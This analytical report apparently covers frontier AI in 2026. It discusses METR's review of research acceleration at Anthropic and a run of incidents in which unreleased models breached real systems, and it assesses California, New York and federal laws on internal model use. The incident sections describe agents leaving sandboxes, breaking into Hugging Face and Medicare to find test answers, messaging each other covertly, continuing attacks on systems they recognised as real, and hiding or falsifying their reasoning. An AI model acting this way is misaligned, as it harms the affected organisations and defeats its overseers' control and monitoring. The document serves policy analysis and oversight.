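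Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, progress in algorithms rises only with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold increase in progress then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times as much, because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work.

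She notes that this agrees well with the staff's own figure of 12. The match is weak evidence because the result depends heavily on the assumed overall pace. If that pace had risen to 1.4 times the old one, as in METR's analysis with all developers' models, algorithms in the example would need to improve 1.8 times as fast, and the required labour uplift would be 3.2 before the adjustment for harder ideas. The argument still shows that a real doubling of overall progress would be incompatible with the small uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2 from METR's experiment.

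### How far to trust the evaluator

Outsiders who can't see the evidence have to judge how far to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, though the company gave METR free use of its models, mostly used for analysing data. METR has other funding, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over six months. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

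The greater pressure on METR is the risk of losing access. A company may not let a critical evaluator in again, and METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could lead to this. METR says it has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so losing access to one company would not end its work. But only Anthropic could have supplied its internal records.

METR had broad but incomplete access. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic thus decided which questions METR could answer, even though METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

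The right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets readers compare assessments and decide how much weight to give each, even without knowing what was left out. In its earlier exercise at four companies, METR stated that, with a few exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. By contrast, the November report was missing most of the best evidence.

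METR's record also counts in its favour. It has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, including in May, when it found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it saw the data, so it was not simply confirming its own view. Its criticism of Anthropic shows that METR will publish unwelcome findings, but not that it would detect a company's attempt to mislead it. When METR released its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it acknowledged that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

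A forecaster can turn these doubts into numbers. Suppose she sees a 30% chance that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. If METR would report a doubling in 80% of the cases where it had happened and in 20% of the cases where it had not, such a report should raise her estimate to 63%, even though she cannot see the evidence behind it. If she thinks that Anthropic's control over access doubles the chance of a mistaken report to 40%, the report should still raise her estimate, but only to 46%.

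She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. METR already took the AECI scores into account in its assessment, and Cotra's article and the November update by Lifland and colleagues both start from that assessment. The evidence Kinniment and colleagues published two weeks later is a more useful check because it concerns public models, which other researchers can test.

The full record could go to Congress or regulators instead of the public. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena it, and regulators could receive regular confidential reports. A second evaluator with the same access would also help, because readers would not have to rely as much on METR's judgement if two independent teams agreed.

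### A second hidden case, and a dispute at OpenAI

On 20 October, METR published its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models carried a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

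METR considered the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Based on examples missing from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In both sections of the August report, the private material was less reassuring than the public text. This is a small sample, but it gives forecasters some reason to assume that what Anthropic leaves out is, on balance, more worrying than what it publishes.

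Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

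The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the investigation and the messages. The accounts may overlap, since an employee could break a rule about sensitive information while trying in good faith to help an evaluator. OpenAI had given METR some access. It had let a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spend three weeks testing the system that monitors its internal agents, and METR published the weaknesses they found on 22 October. But if Korbak's account is right, other employees now have reason to be guarded in interviews, and an evaluator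 may never learn what they left out.

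## Incidents with unreleased models and the argument over keeping models internal

People other than evaluators and employees also find out what unreleased models can do. In the summer of 2026, several organisations found out because an unreleased model had got into their computer systems, usually while its developer was testing it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose model was responsible.

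Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents got onto the internet anyway and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's solutions. OpenAI first called the most capable model involved a "pre-release model". A week later, OpenAI (2026) clarified that this was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month according to Fortune (2026), played a smaller part.

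OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving messages for one another. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was. Between 10 and 12 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI began to uncover this only on 19 July, after a security alert.

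The agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to harm Hugging Face. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading program would have accepted, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had run them without many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. In later tests, ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring reasoning text would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. An unreleased model run by its developer can therefore be more dangerous than a safeguarded product used by a customer, at least when the customer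 isn't trying to misuse it.

The intrusion is also an awkward case for forecasting questions. From 16 July the public knew that an AI agent could break into a well-known technology company, but not which developer had built the agent. A question that required an announcement by the developer could not have resolved before 21 July, and a question about products on sale might not have covered the prototype.

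### Other cases in 2026

After the intrusion, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their records and found more incidents. In many of them, the developer or an outside tester had turned off safeguards, so the version involved was not generally available, even when the model itself was.

| Who or what was affected | Model | Release status at the time | Date | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
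| Three organisations, in Anthropic's tests | Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Research model unreleased; not stated for the other two | From April | Organisations from 27 July; public on 30 July |
| Outside accounts and services, in British government tests | GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 | Sol released; Mythos 5 restricted | Late July | OpenAI on 3 August; public on 4 August |
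| A real website, in an outside firm's tests | OpenAI models, unnamed | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI on 29 July; public on 4 August |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI agent, unnamed | Internal; later release not known | 19 June | Agency emailed on 10 September; public by 24 September |
| An unnamed government website | OpenAI model, unnamed | Internal; later release not known | June | Public in October |
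| Someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | Model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family | Before Sol's release | 26 June | Public in October |

Anthropic began its search on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but they did.

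Opus 4.7 got into a company's database and continued the attack in all four runs, even after noting in its reasoning text that the system was real. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real machines. The internal research model, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as not intended for general release, broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything, and they might never have found out without Anthropic's search.

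The UK AI Security Institute found 19 similar events in its own tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol caused two of them. It also reports that the institute detected the activity on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August, so a government body knew about it before the developer did.

The Australian government had to wait much longer to learn of a breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Medicare portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, but took another 29 days to email the agency responsible. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office found out nine days after that.

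Australia's prime minister was angry about the delay after an OpenAI agent hacked Medicare (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). He also said that nobody was believed to have lost personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The first 54 days of the delay are partly excusable because OpenAI had to search billions of runs, but the next 29 are harder to defend. The breach has strengthened the case for an Australian AI safety law, and the European Commission reportedly plans to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic.

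*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused its request. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Incidents also affected private individuals. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* mentions that agents edited a high-school teacher's chemistry site to leave data for other agents.

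In a case that did not begin with a hacking test, OpenAI told a model in limited internal use to report a result only on the company's Slack messaging service, but the model also posted it publicly, according to IT Brief New Zealand. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring and then let some staff use the model again.

The published cases are probably a small part of the total. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of these may be harmless, but the public can't tell how many.

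### The warnings of 2025

In January 2025 METR argued that testing a model just before release would make sense if AI, like a car or a toy, mainly endangered its customers. A powerful model can also harm the public before release. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and AI agents can pursue goals nobody gave them. METR added that secret development exposes people to these risks without their knowledge or consent.

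Three months later, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research described two scenarios for models in internal use. In the first, a company automates its research with a "scheming" AI, one that covertly pursues its own goals. The AI gains access and resources unnoticed, and people lose control of it. In the second, AI speeds up a company's research so much that the company gains enormous power without being seen to, which could disrupt democratic institutions.

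The 2026 incidents bear out METR's warning about misaligned agents, including its point that the problem could arise even during training, as it did at OpenAI. But METR's examples were worse than anything yet disclosed. They included agents that sabotage AI research, copy their own weights to outside computers and recruit human supporters.

Anthropic at first described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that everything was a simulation. This is a fair account of the research model, which stopped, but not of Opus 4.7, which continued. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to two alignment problems as well as poor security. The models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow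 task.

The evidence on theft is more mixed. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes a hacker who obtained information about OpenAI's model designs in 2023, and an American government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in 2025. Unauthorised users also gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. No one is known to have taken a leading model's weights in any of these cases, so the most serious kind of theft remains hypothetical. Catastrophic misuse by employees is also still hypothetical. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because the companies hold the records and would be reluctant to publicise a case.

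Apollo's first scenario has come partly true. OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them, and the company took about two months to understand what was happening. But the agents were seeking test answers, not long-term power, and they discussed their plans openly in their reasoning text. The second scenario is still hypothetical. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace supports that scenario's first step, faster research, but not the later ones.

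### What employees told Axios

Mills's Axios article of 24 November 2026 suggests that the problem has grown since the summer. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, describe models at Anthropic and OpenAI that are far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. According to the article, recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, although the models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it. If that is true, monitoring the reasoning text, OpenAI's main remedy after the Hugging Face intrusion, could become less reliable just as companies come to depend on it.

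The number of people who spoke to Mills is good evidence that the debate is real, but it is not good evidence of how many employees share these fears, because worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a journalist.

In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denied the gap. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. It also said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed a recent model's pretraining to improve security.

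### Four policies for a dangerous model

A model can be too dangerous to release because criminals would misuse it or because its developer can't reliably control it. The best policy depends on which of these is the problem.

According to Mills, some people want the leading companies to keep their most capable models internal and sell products for business, science and mathematics instead of access to the models themselves. This policy works best against misuse, since a company can watch its own staff far more closely than millions of customers. It also stops rivals from training copies on the models' answers.

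The main objection to keeping models internal is that it concentrates power. A few people would decide in secret how to use a very capable system, and METR doubts that society wants this. If the model speeds up research, its owner's lead could grow every month, and competitors would feel pressure to keep their own best models internal too. The public would also lose the independent tests and user reports that follow a release.

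Delaney and Acharya see advantages in a period of internal use but want the government to oversee it. They propose compulsory disclosure about internal models, earlier government testing and help defending models against foreign spies. They doubt that companies would adopt strict enough security on their own, because it slows research and could let a less careful rival get ahead. Their proposals would restore some scrutiny and reduce the risk of theft, but the company would still hold much of the power. Internal use is a bad choice if the developer can't control the model, because it puts the model close to the company's code, its computing clusters and the training of its successors.

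Restricted access gives defenders a head start, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing did. OpenAI has a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Delaney and Acharya call the time between a capability's first appearance and its release an "adaptation buffer".

The difficulty is choosing whom to trust. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme only after OpenAI's own agents had broken in. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, responded by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Admitting victims quickly, as OpenAI did here, is a reasonable answer when the victim is a well-known company, but a small hospital might not know that such a programme exists.

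Partners also often receive versions with fewer safeguards, and several of the summer's incidents happened in outside testers' environments. Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow certain rules. Tests should normally run without internet access, with live monitoring, and with limits stated as instructions in the prompt. Anthropic was still preparing similar rules for partners who use Mythos 5 in their ordinary work.

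**Release with safeguards.** OpenAI has long favoured "iterative deployment", introducing models in steps and learning from each one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that the failures the company saw in limited internal use strengthened the case for this approach. Anthropic chose release with safeguards for Fable 5. Release lets more people share the benefits, lets outsiders test the model, and means no company keeps the capability to itself. The incidents provide another argument, since Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did in the July cases.

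But safeguards can obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked their requests because the safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Many small organisations can't afford to run one, so a quick way to verify defenders and lift the restrictions for them would help these organisations more. Neither measure would prevent someone from stealing a model's weights and removing its safeguards.

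Some of the insiders in Mills's article want companies to stop training new models entirely. The best case for this comes from METR's 2025 point that thieves can steal a model's weights for as long as they exist, even after the company switches off access to the model. Only deleting the weights, or never training the model, removes that risk.

Both companies have tried limited versions of this policy. OpenAI encrypted the prototype behind the Hugging Face intrusion but did not say it had deleted the prototype. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and Parekh reports a second pause in September. Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

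The usual objection to a pause is that competitors will carry on. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar hacking abilities soon, so a careful company that stopped alone might only give up its influence and leave defenders with weaker tools. Supporters of a pause reply that companies should stop together. Anthropic said in August that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down.

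The objection is much stronger against one company ending all training than against shelving a single model. OpenAI gave up its prototype in July and still released a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September. If a developer can't contain a model, shelving it is the best of the four policies until containment improves. If misuse is the only serious worry, restricting access at first and then releasing the model with safeguards gives the public more of the benefit and leaves the developer with less power.

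### Forecasting before training

Except for a halt to all training, these policies take effect only once a dangerous model exists. METR proposed that developers act sooner by testing for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, forecasting what future models will be able to do, and avoiding training models that their safeguards could not handle.

Early testing can itself be dangerous, as the Hugging Face intrusion happened during such a test. A developer has to decide how securely to contain a model before the test shows what the model can do, so the forecast is at least as important as the test.

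Suppose a company expects its next model to solve 40% of a set of difficult hacking tasks but sees a one-in-ten chance that it will solve more than 70%. The company should build its test environment for the stronger model, because excess security would take some time and money, while too little could harm people who never agreed to take part. It should also test the model partway through training. If the unfinished model already solves 50%, the company should stop and strengthen the environment before continuing.

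Forecasts of test scores can miss new kinds of behaviour. OpenAI probably could not have predicted from rising scores on hacking tasks that separate agents would start exchanging messages, so developers also need to watch models while they train. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning text whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity.

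## American laws on internal use: California, New York and the federal proposal

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves what to tell the public about their unreleased models. American law requires some reporting on such models, but mostly to state officials and in confidence. California has required it since January 2026, and New York will from 1 January 2027. Congress has considered several proposals but passed none.

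### California's SB 53

A legal trigger is an event, such as training, internal use or sale, that makes a legal duty apply. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has several triggers. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must send the state regular reports on internal use.

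The revenue test could miss a company that doesn't sell AI. A well-funded start-up that kept every model for its own research might have almost no revenue, in which case it would not have to send the state regular reports on internal use, however capable its models were.

Under California's SB 53, a company deploys a model when it lets a third party use, change or copy it, or build it into other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Staff use is therefore not deployment, and neither is a test by an outside evaluator such as METR. When Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, the company did not have to publish anything about it. Giving selected business partners access through Glasswing in April did count as deployment, even though the public still couldn't use the model.

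The duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
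- evade the control of its developer or user

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk can come from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it, so a model that never leaves the company can pose one. The definition does not cover slower harms, such as the one Stix and colleagues feared, in which a company uses an internal model to gain an overwhelming lead in research.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Developers must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons.

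A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model, giving the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. A developer does not have to publish a report for a model it never deploys.

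Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. It can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Few incidents qualify. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

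OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion only if the agents' conduct amounted to deception of this kind, which is debatable. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to tell an organisation that a model has entered its systems, so Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach any sooner under the law.

SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with the relevant authority inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. This part of SB 53 does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so it would not protect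 a researcher who took such concerns to an evaluator like METR.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue and far less for the companies with the strongest models. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, late amendments weakened the bill: they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and dropped some risk assessments for models in internal use.

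Suppose a large developer has a model far better than anything on sale and never releases it. A state official could read the company's framework and quarterly summaries, would hear about any qualifying incident, and might infer from these that a strong internal model exists. But SB 53 does not require the summaries to include the model's name, the date staff started using it, its test scores or what it can access. The official could not use SB 53 to demand the underlying results or to test the model. If the model were outstanding at legal work or pure mathematics and the company saw no catastrophic risk in it, the official might never learn of it.

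Even an accurate summary can mislead by leaving things out. METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report was more reassuring than the private one. A state official who receives only a summary can't make that comparison.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

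As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53, including its thresholds and its definitions of deployment and catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to those in SB 53. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls other provisions, such as the deadline for reporting incidents, a marked departure from SB 53.

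| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state accepts |
| Incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe an incident occurred |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
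| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and large developers will pay for it. Each developer's disclosure statement will identify the company, its main owners and its contacts. The state will know from these whom to ask, which California has to work out for itself, but the statements won't show which models a company has.

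The office can also pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies. SB 53 expressly allows officials to share incident and whistleblower reports but does not mention sharing the summaries.

New York's most useful addition is the office's power to make rules, including further reporting requirements. The office could probably use this power to ask for a list of internal models without a new law. But the RAISE Act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A company could keep an internal model out of the state by choosing which of its own offices may use it, which would be hard to do with a popular product.

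### The federal Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on the day California's governor signed SB 53. Their bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Officials could then examine the model itself, which neither state law provides for.

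The bill's main sanction is a ban on deployment by any developer that has not complied. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a company that never meant to release a model could ignore the ban.

The bill's fine of at least $1 million a day also applies to a developer that refuses to take part or to hand over materials, whether or not it releases anything. Kwon and Casper therefore slightly overstate the gap when they conclude that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for purely internal systems. They are right that enforcement is a problem in practice, because the department can ask only for a model it knows about. A company could also argue that a model used for its own research is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the bill requires.

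The bill went to a Senate committee. A later draft from Sen. Blackburn's office includes a testing programme under the same section headings.

### What Washington did in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a much broader law, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as part of an unusually active few weeks that also included an AI safety bill in Illinois and a White House order on AI security.

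Accounts differ on what the draft would have done to state laws. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that it would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not have overridden California's disclosure law or the Illinois bill, but also quotes a critic, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who said that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

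In July the same two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which does cover internal use. Large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of internal-use risks every three months and report any incident within 72 hours. Loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have qualified.

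The bill places its strictest duties on "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed, independent organisation to assess its risks, including those from internal use. The assessors would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the government at least every six months. This would give officials a check on the company's own account, which both state laws lack. But a company with no revenue would also be exempt from these duties, because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds.

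The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. These orders would be the government's only legal way to restrict a model on those grounds, which should prevent another improvised measure like the export controls of June 2026. LawAI, a legal research group, argues for legislation on similar grounds and criticises an earlier government response for relying on powers that were not designed for frontier AI.

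In the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin referred to an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week. She said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The sponsors want one national standard instead of differing state rules. Their bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though a state could argue that its existing duties are not "new". If the state laws became unenforceable immediately, there would be a gap before the federal requirements were in place, because the bill gives developers a year to publish their frameworks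 and the Commerce Department 180 days to set up a reporting channel.

Federal efforts have not yet displaced the state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before House committees. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed only one as enacted by August, a 2025 law on intimate images published without consent. The White House has pushed for a national standard since 2025, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

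### A model used for four months and never sold

Larkfield, the invented developer from the first section, now has more than $500 million in revenue and engineers in both states. It trains a new model, Plover, using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Staff use Plover extensively from 1 February to 31 May 2027, and Larkfield improves it every week but never offers it to anyone else. The company files its reports at the end of each quarter.

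| Date | Duty in California | Duty in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Have a published framework | Have a published framework and a disclosure statement on file |
| 1 February, use begins | Follow the framework's steps for reviewing risks and safeguards | The same |
| Each weekly improvement | None, unless Larkfield's framework sets one | The same |
| 31 March | Send a summary of any internal-use risk assessment | The same |
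| 10 April, Larkfield discovers a critical safety incident | Report it by 25 April | Report it by 13 April |
| 31 May, use ends | None | None |
| 30 June | Send the next summary | The same |

If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Larkfield would have to tell an appropriate authority by 11 April under either law. It would never have to publish a transparency report on Plover.

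Plover has had eight weekly updates by 31 March and gets nine more before staff stop using it. If Larkfield last assessed the model in January, an honest March summary would describe a version that no longer exists. The June summary would arrive a month after staff had stopped using the model. Both summaries could be accurate and still leave both states unaware of how much Plover had improved.

The Risk Evaluation Act's ban on deployment would never apply to Plover. Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield would send a similar quarterly summary to the federal government. If Larkfield were a very large developer, its independent assessors would also have to warn the government within seven days of finding that new abilities had invalidated their last assessment. These warnings would suit a model that changes every week much better than a quarterly summary does.

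### Unclear scope, fixed dates and unchecked reports

Plover's case illustrates the gaps that Kwon and Casper find in these laws. Neither state defines "extensively". Internal use might become extensive when 50 engineers have access, when the model has run for a month or when the company depends on its work. The line is hard to draw because a model that writes code for its successor is both doing useful work and taking part in research.

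Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duties on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or whether it can access sensitive infrastructure. Another option is to start the duties once a company uses a set amount of computing power to run a model. This threshold would be easier to check, but it could cover a harmless model that runs all day and exempt a dangerous one that runs for an hour.

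Fixed reporting dates also work poorly for internal models. A product has versions, and customers complain when it changes too often, but a company can retrain an internal model daily, connect it to other models or split it into several variants. Both states let the developer define which changes are large enough to require new disclosures. A company could honestly call each of Plover's 17 updates minor even if together they transformed the model. Kwon and Casper propose additional triggers for disclosure, such as evidence of sophisticated deception or use in a new high-stakes task. They also propose keeping records of every change for inspectors to examine.

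The most serious gap is that officials depend on what companies disclose. New York's office could probably make rules that define "extensively" and require reports after major updates, but officials would still have to take those reports on trust. Incident reports don't solve this problem, because they arrive after something has gone wrong and contain little about normal operations. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and that drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins. The FRONTIER Act's independent assessors would come closer to that kind of oversight than anything in the state laws.

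### What a useful report would contain

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave the contents of an internal-use summary almost entirely to the developer. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for developers to answer.

| Subject | What developers would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to released ones; scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro; the share of internal computing that goes to running internal models; sudden jumps in areas such as hacking |
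| Usage | The tasks the models do; whether they usually work unsupervised for seconds, minutes, hours or days; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how |
| Safeguards | Monitoring, logging and human approval; whether testers have tried to make a model fool its monitors; results of tests for misalignment and of how easily people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules for staff; warning signs and planned responses; how often the company reviews its practices; roughly how many people have access, and how senior they are |

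The questions about usage are probably the most valuable for officials, because the answers show how much damage a faulty model could do before anyone noticed. A model that works alone for days on its successor's training code is a greater concern than an equally capable one used where an engineer reads every change. Benchmark scores matter more to forecasters, but a fixed list of benchmarks would soon be out of date. Mythos 5 had reached 80% on SWE-Bench Pro by June 2026, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that both of their examples may be getting too easy for the best models.

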